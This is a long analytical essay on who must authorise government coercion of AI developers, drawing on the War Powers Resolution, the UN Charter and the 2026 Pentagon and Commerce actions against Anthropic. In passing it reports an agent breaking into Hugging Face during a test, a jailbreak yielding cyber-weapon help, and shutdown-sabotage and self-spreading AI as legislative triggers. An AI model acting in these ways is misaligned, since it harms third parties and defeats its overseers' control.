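# Legislative and International Authorisation for Government Coercion of AI Developers

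## Coercion of AI developers and the rules for authorising force

Government coercion of an AI developer is any state measure that the developer cannot lawfully or practically refuse. Such measures range from a letter ordering a company to withdraw a model to an air strike on a data centre in another country. People who accept that governments will sometimes need these measures disagree about whether officials should first have to get approval from a domestic legislature or, when the target is abroad, from an international body.

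The question became practical in June 2026, when a US government export-control directive led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of its most capable models from all customers. Little law addresses it directly. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. The US Congress has passed no statute allocating the power to halt an AI system. Partly for that reason, people debating the question borrow from the rules on military force, where lawyers have long argued over who must approve a coercive act and how soon.

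### Compulsion and restraint

The test of coercion is whether the developer can refuse. Later in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company complied under protest, Perez writes, but the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements, so OpenAI could legally have refused. It is harder to say whether it could have refused in practice, two weeks after a competitor had lost two models to a directive. Cases like this are why the test includes practical as well as legal inability to refuse.

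Governments can coerce AI developers through compulsion or restraint. A government might compel a developer to supply a model to the armed forces or remove a safeguard from it. Under the Defense Production Act, a US statute of 1950, the president can require firms to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. A government might also restrain a developer by ordering it to withdraw a model from sale or stop training a new one.

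One measure can both compel developers and restrain them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require large developers to build and preserve the technical means of disabling their own models, and to use those means when the Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency order. It is useful to distinguish the first requirement, which is compulsion, from the second, which is restraint, because the reasons for them differ. A government that wants a model for its own use can often wait for a vote, though less so in wartime, while a government trying to stop a model that is already doing damage may not be able to.

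### From a binding order to an armed attack

The mildest measure is a binding order, in which an official tells one company to do or stop doing something specific and can punish it for disobeying. Under the Kill Switch bill, officials could order a developer to block suspicious accounts, cut the computing power behind a model, disable one capability or shut the whole system down, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, without giving officials direct access to its servers. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

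A licence requirement goes further because it reverses the default. A company subject to orders may act until an official stops it; a company that needs a licence may not act until an official agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes as models the US agencies that certify aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. An AI developer would have to make a case for the safety of its model before development began, much as a reactor company needs one permit to build and a further licence to operate. The executive order on AI that the president signed a week before the June directive expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the directive had created a licensing regime anyway, since officials had shown that they could force a model off the market. (Writers on licensing often use "approval"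 for the government's approval of a company's product. The approval at issue in this debate is somebody else's approval of what the government does.)

In a seizure, officials take control of chips, buildings or copies of a model, so the developer can no longer choose to disobey. In covert sabotage, a state secretly damages a project, for instance by corrupting a training run or disabling a data centre's power supply. The most likely target is a project abroad that domestic orders cannot reach.

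In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that an international limit on AI development would need credible enforcement, which in extreme cases might mean military force of the kind states have used against nuclear programmes. He also discusses a RAND report on even more drastic measures against a self-spreading AI system, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. He doubts that even these would be sure to work.

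This ranking is based on the means a government uses, and it is a poor guide to the damage a developer suffers. A single binding order can remove a product from the world market, while seizing a few racks of chips might cost a large company very little.

### Why governments reach for compute

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It also means the amount of calculation those chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

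Most proposals for restraint target compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for this, drawing on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Officials can find large training runs because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power. Governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from a buyer. Legislators can also write a compute threshold into law, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That was roughly the scale of the most powerful systems in 2024, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

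Chips are also scarce, and a few companies own most of them. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. A government that wants to stop a developer can therefore often go to the company that owns the chips.

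Weights are much harder to control. Those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training routinely leaves copies on many machines. Barnett points out that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone, even when the developer is honest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that once a developer has published the weights, a hosting site can take down its own copy, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not reverse the release even if it wanted to.

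This is worse for a government that wants to restrain a developer, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Restraint is therefore easiest before or during training. In an emergency, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), switching off a system that is still inside data centres is fairly simple technically, but switching off one that has spread to personal computers is much harder. If approval arrives after the weights have escaped, there may be nothing left to enforce. Copying helps a state that wants to compel a developer to hand over a model, because the state needs only one copy and the developer cannot reliably get it back.

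Control of compute also has weaknesses, which matter for authorisation because the approving body has to judge the evidence. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s. If 100,000 such chips are enough for a frontier training run, less than 1% of the stock would suffice, so smuggling a small share of the chips could defeat a limit that five large companies obey. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett collects, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

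Governments also cannot easily check what a data centre is doing. Ansari finds that officials in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who are trying to hide their activity. Meters built into the chips might help, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Wasil and colleagues observe that a state can monitor another using satellites, energy data and customs records without anyone's permission, but it needs the suspected state's consent to carry out inspections. A government that asks an international body to approve action against a hidden data centre may therefore have only evidence gathered without an inspection.

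### Four forms of authorisation

Prior specific approval is consent to a particular measure before a government takes it, such as a vote to permit a strike on a named facility or an order against a named model. It gives the approving body the most control but also takes the most time.

Standing delegation is a statute, passed in advance, that lets the executive act case by case without returning to the legislature. The Kill Switch bill is an example. Congress would set the triggers once, including an AI system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Homeland Security secretary would then decide whether to act in each case, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

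Legislating in advance is difficult because legislators have to guess which cases will come up. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill's definitions exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. Broadband Breakfast reports that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The new power therefore might well not have applied to the break-in that prompted the bill.

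Confirmation is approval given after an emergency measure has begun. Officials can act at once, but the measure lapses unless a majority approves it within a set time.

International approval comes from the UN Security Council or from a body that states create by treaty. No treaty body has power over AI compute. Proposals for one, including an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, are still concepts or in early negotiation, according to Ansari. Wasil and colleagues leave open what powers such an institution should have and how it should reach decisions. States could design one to vote on every case or to act under a standing mandate, so the choice between these forms also arises internationally.

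An important difference between authorisation rules is what happens when the approving body does nothing. A measure that needs prior approval never starts, and one that needs confirmation after it has begun comes to an end. Under a standing delegation, the executive can carry on unless legislators who object assemble a majority to stop it.

### The American rules on war

Under the US Constitution, Congress holds the power to declare war and the president commands the armed forces. After the Vietnam War, Congress tried to define the boundary between these powers in the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), which it passed over President Nixon's veto. Section 2(c) limits the president's power to send forces into hostilities to three situations: a declaration of war, a specific statutory authorisation, or a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces.

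Without a declaration of war, the Resolution requires the president to report in writing to the leaders of both houses within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities, giving the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. The president must end the operation within 60 days of the report arriving or falling due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation, extends the period or cannot physically meet because of an attack. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires continuing the operation during a prompt withdrawal. The limit is therefore about 62 days from the first action, or 92 with the extra 30.

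The War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit is in form a confirmation rule, but its meaning is disputed. The Congressional Research Service, in *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), reads the sixty days mainly as time for Congress to authorise an operation that otherwise lacks authority. Some readers instead take them as permission to fight for any reason until they run out, which the Service finds hard to square with section 2(c) and with a later clause under which the Resolution gives the president no new power. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would need to specify whether the official has the power to begin, because a deadline for confirmation does not by itself settle that.

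Congress also reserved the power to end hostilities sooner by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. After a Supreme Court decision cast doubt on this method, Congress added a faster procedure for joint resolutions and bills, which the president can veto.

Under section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution, a statute can be read as authorising hostilities only if it does so specifically and states that this is its purpose. A treaty needs implementing legislation that does the same. Under this rule, a general AI statute or a ratified treaty on compute limits would not permit the president to bomb a data centre.

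### The UN Charter

The basic rule on force between states is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. The article covers international relations, so it does not apply to a government's order to a domestic company.

The Security Council can authorise force that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would otherwise forbid. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. It can then choose measures without armed force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations or communications, which would include an embargo on AI chips. If it considers those measures inadequate, or they have already failed, it can authorise action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

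Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council therefore cannot act against developers in the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI development, if that country's government objects.

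Self-defence is the main exception. Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must report its actions to the Council immediately. The War Powers Resolution imposes a somewhat similar reporting duty on the president, but the president's authority ends if Congress does nothing for sixty days, whereas a state defending itself may continue if the Council does not act. The Resolution does not define "hostilities", and lawyers disagree about whether the less visible measures against compute and software would count as hostilities or as a "use of force" under the Charter.

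### Who must approve, and when

People disagree about who must approve government coercion of AI developers, and when. Within a country, approval could come from the legislature or from an executive acting on powers it already holds. For action abroad, it could come from the UN Security Council, a treaty body or the government that wants to act. Some people hold that certain orders violate a developer's rights whichever body approves them.

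Consent might come years earlier in a general statute, just before the measure, or within a fixed period afterwards. A person's view on who must consent does not determine their view on when. Someone can insist on approval by Congress and still accept a vote two months after the measure, if a dangerous model is spreading and the alternative is to do nothing. Someone else can accept a broad statute as sufficient for orders to withdraw a product, but require a new vote before the government sends saboteurs or aircraft to a data centre abroad.

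## Washington's orders and threats against Anthropic in 2026

In the first half of 2026 the US government used or threatened both kinds of coercion against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon tried to make the company supply its Claude models without two restrictions on their use. In June the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led the company to withdraw two newer models. Officials relied on powers that Congress had already delegated with other situations in mind, and did not ask it to approve either measure. Judges and lawyers have argued since then over how far those statutes reach.

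### The Pentagon's demand

The parties agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

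In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Officials objected to letting a supplier restrict how the armed forces lawfully use a product they have bought. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but worries about the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

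Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

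Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and the department's partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

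### What the Defense Production Act lets the government demand

Rozenshtein (2026) examined the statute in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the day after the ultimatum. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but he did not think the company's position under the DPA was secure.

The president's main power comes from 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), which lets him issue priority orders that move the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies do this routinely, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it. The president can also require a company to accept and perform a contract it does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials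 used allocation to ration aluminium and copper. The Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but courts have rarely tested them.

Whether the Pentagon could have used them depends on what it wanted. If it wanted the same model with two contract terms deleted, officials could describe that as an existing product on new conditions, and Congress expressly let the president set conditions when allocating services. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was asking for a new product.

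Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have claimed that the Defense Production Act lets them order products a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and that it did not. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges look for clear words from Congress before accepting a claim of sweeping power, also favours a narrower reading of the Act.

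Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), companies may reject a priority order for an item they do not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet their regular terms of sale. However, Commerce can direct otherwise in either case, so this protection depends on the executive's discretion.

Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government in the argument over contract terms. He was more doubtful that officials could order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove safety behaviour. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the DPA's definition of services covers the development of critical technology. A magistrate judge once refused to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, but the government relied on the All Writs Act, which contains no power to compel production. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech claim.

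Hegseth went ahead with the designation instead, so the courts have not had to settle these questions. Rozenshtein pointed out that a threat can work without a court victory if the company believes it enough to change its behaviour. Ignoring a DPA order can bring criminal penalties, and he expected Anthropic to comply with one under protest and ask a court for emergency relief.

### The designation under section 3252

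On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

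One of the two statutes he used was 10 U.S.C. 3252. Congress passed it in 2010, fearing that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier where there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The power covers those systems and certain equipment bought for them, but not other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

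Before the secretary orders an exclusion, Congress also requires him to consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees of the reasons. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Hegseth relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated three days after the announcements. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party. He wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions and had gone to the press while private talks continued. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders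 had questioned a use of Claude during active operations that the existing contract permitted.

Anthropic answered each of these points. It submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The "approval role" was an offer to consider exceptions to the two restrictions if officials called the company in real time. As for the operation, Michael later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

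Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that Anthropic was likely to win and was suffering irreparable harm, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the injunction blocked the designation and barred enforcement of the president's directive. The government appealed.

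On 27 August she entered final judgment and made the injunction permanent. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check* (2026) identifies three grounds, any one of which would have supported the result:

- Officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Lin pointed to their own statements about the company's "arrogance" and to an email of 4 March, a day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.
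- The government had permanently excluded the company without the advance notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of its technology if officials had asked.
- The designation went beyond section 3252 and was arbitrary. Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, and the department admitted procedural errors.

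The government also conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*.

The government's lawyers had argued in July that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them the way it inspects hardware. That worry is reasonable, and it may explain why officials cared so much about trusting the supplier. But it applies to every large model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier in itself than the others. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

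### The other designation, which an appeals court upheld

Hegseth had made a parallel determination under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that determination in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost.

The 2018 act is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September, the judges held by two votes to one that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He cited tasks Claude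 had refused for government users and the argument over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government models after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The law firm adds that the parties had since resolved the refusals. Lin had discussed one such incident, in which the model refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

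The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for its advocacy. It also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were sufficient process. Duffy had noted in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the 2018 act would give a company thirty days' notice and an opportunity to respond. Hegseth avoided that delay by determining that an urgent national security interest required immediate action.

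Both results can stand because the two courts applied different statutes, and Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott that went well beyond Pentagon procurement. But the judges disagreed about why officials acted, and they described the product differently. Lin treated the two restrictions as purely contractual, while Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce them through training. That difference could matter if the Pentagon returned to the DPA. If the restrictions are built into the model, officials would be asking for a changed model, and that demand has the weaker legal basis.

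Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress meant the 2018 act to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor will now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation as a threat. Her warning bears on whether the designation counts as coercion. A government does not coerce a company by ceasing to buy from it, and Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's terms. But a designation also requires other contractors to keep the company's products out of their defence work, and a smaller developer that depended on those customers might not be able to refuse in practice.

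On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported their argument that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it afterwards. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

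Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to take the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, regardless of Lin's decision on the other designation.

### The Commerce letter of 12 June

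The June order came from a different department, and the government did not announce it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs, and the department does not publish the letters. It has sent them fairly regularly to stop American firms shipping chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

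This much broader letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two accounts of what happened. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the government's decision, saying that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, the company refused, and officials reluctantly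 turned to export controls.

Anthropic maintained that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. The company said the government had known of the vulnerabilities before the release of Fable 5, and that people could find them using other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

It is hard to choose between these accounts. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), reviewers at the National Security Agency had shared Amazon's concerns, so the alarm did not come only from a company with commercial interests. But more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order, which made it easier to suspect that the February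 quarrel had played some part in it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

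### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence uses, in listed countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

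The regulation fits the order badly. It concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for a requirement that ignores country and use. The interim-controls power is broader, but officials using it still have to show that someone is exporting, re-exporting or transferring a controlled technology.

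A company clearly exports technology if it sends a model's weights to a customer in another country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. But Fable 5's users never receive the weights. They send prompts over the internet to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and send back answers.

Commerce had long treated that kind of arrangement as a service outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

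One of the two main arguments for the government relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a Chinese laboratory copy much of a model's ability, officials could argue that access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs in the case of ordinary software, even though a skilled programmer can often work back from a finished program to its source code.

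The other argument, which Rozenshtein raised, is that some answers might be controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for building a cyber weapon. This theory avoids the question of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it would support an order only against dangerous outputs, and Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

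Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, and more plausible than the supply-chain designation. Officials would have had a strong legal basis for an order covering model weights, but that order would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff and would not have affected ordinary users. The strongest evidence against the order they actually issued is probably the Commerce Department's own past opinions.

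In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address part of the problem by letting Commerce regulate remote access to items its export rules already cover. The bill was still pending at the end of June, when Mayer Brown wrote that it was a sign Congress thought Commerce lacked the power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Even if the bill became law, Commerce might still have to establish that a model is a controlled item, since it had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

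Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that Fable 5's answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic controls. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left the court no order to overturn. No ruling appears to have been reported, and it remains unsettled whether remote access is an export.

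### What Congress had authorised

In both episodes, the executive could draw on powers Congress had given it. Officials could put military orders for Claude ahead of other customers', exclude a supplier that threatened defence systems, and control exports of sensitive technology. But Congress had not voted on whether the military could demand an AI model free of its maker's restrictions, or on whether Commerce could cut off access to a model running on American servers.

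These statutes also gave legislators little to do once officials decided to act. Section 3252 required Hegseth to notify committees, and he sent the letters at the same time as the designation, without describing any less intrusive measures he had considered. Duffy observes that by 27 February lawmakers seemed to have contributed only one letter, in which four senior senators from both parties urged the two sides to keep talking. In her view, Congress could have held hearings, demanded information or legislated. Rozenshtein blamed the whole February dispute on the absence of legislation. He argued that Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

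The August judgment suggests how far courts will protect Congress's role. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1994 that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The company was much more successful in arguing that agencies lacked statutory authority. Lin found against several that had cut off Claude solely because the president told them to, since federal law forbids agencies to impose sanctions that no statute authorises. So a developer can sometimes enforce the limits of a delegation, if it can afford to sue and the measure lasts long enough for a judge to rule.

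The June order ended through negotiation after 18 days, and Anthropic made commitments about its future models that no federal statute had required. Earlier that month, Amodei had written that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department had blocked two of Anthropic's models without publishing any such assessment, and it kept the power to do so again.

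## The case for approval by the legislature first

In both disputes with Anthropic, the officials who wanted a measure also decided whether it was justified. People who favour approval by the legislature think another branch should make that decision. In the weaker version, officials need a statute that clearly covers their actions, and in the stronger version they also need a legislative vote on the particular measure. Most of the reasoning comes from older arguments about war and emergency powers, and it fits some orders to AI companies better than others.

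### The argument from war powers

James Madison gave the classic version of this argument in 1793, while debating President Washington's war powers with Alexander Hamilton. Madison praised the Constitution for leaving the question of war to the legislature, because otherwise "the trust and the temptation would be too great for any one man". Liberty Fund, a publisher of historical political texts, reproduces the passage. The Virginia Quarterly Review quotes his list of the temptations war offers the executive: an army to direct, money to spend, offices to fill and glory to gain. In a 1798 letter to Thomas Jefferson, reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 11*, he wrote that the executive is the branch "most interested in war, & most prone to it".

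Applied to coercion in general, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- The executive carries out coercion, and it gains power, money or prestige by doing so.
- People who gain from a measure tend to overestimate the need for it.
- A mistaken measure can do serious harm that nobody can later undo.
- Legislators gain less from the measure, and some of them have political reasons to question it.
- There is usually time to ask them first.
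- The executive should therefore get the legislature's consent before it acts.

The claim that the executive gains from coercion is convincing for compulsion. A government that forces a developer to supply an unrestricted model gains a military or surveillance capability, much as a president at war gains a larger army. Officials who shut down a model gain no such capability, and they may anger its users and investors. They can still benefit by extracting promises or punishing a critic. The Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions after Anthropic made commitments that no statute required, and Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

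Lasting harm also depends on the type of coercion. A company can put a model back on sale, as Anthropic did in July, although a smaller developer might have lost its customers by then. If officials take a copy of a company's weights, the company cannot reliably recover it.

Legislators may be less independent than the argument assumes. Justice Robert Jackson observed in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills, that a president leads a party as well as a government, and can often use party loyalty to get what he has no legal power to order.

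Orders to a domestic company also differ from war because the company can sue. A court blocked one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic within a month, whereas an American judge is very unlikely to stop an air strike on a foreign country. Officials also regularly order companies to ground unsafe aircraft or close dangerous mines under general statutes, without a legislative vote on each order.

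Anyone who wants Congress to vote on individual orders to AI developers therefore has to explain why AI differs from other regulated industries. For compulsion there is a good explanation, because compelling a developer could give the government a powerful capability, whereas an aviation regulator gains no military power by grounding an airliner. For restraint, the argument from war better supports the weaker requirement that Congress set clear limits in advance.

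### The steel seizure of 1952

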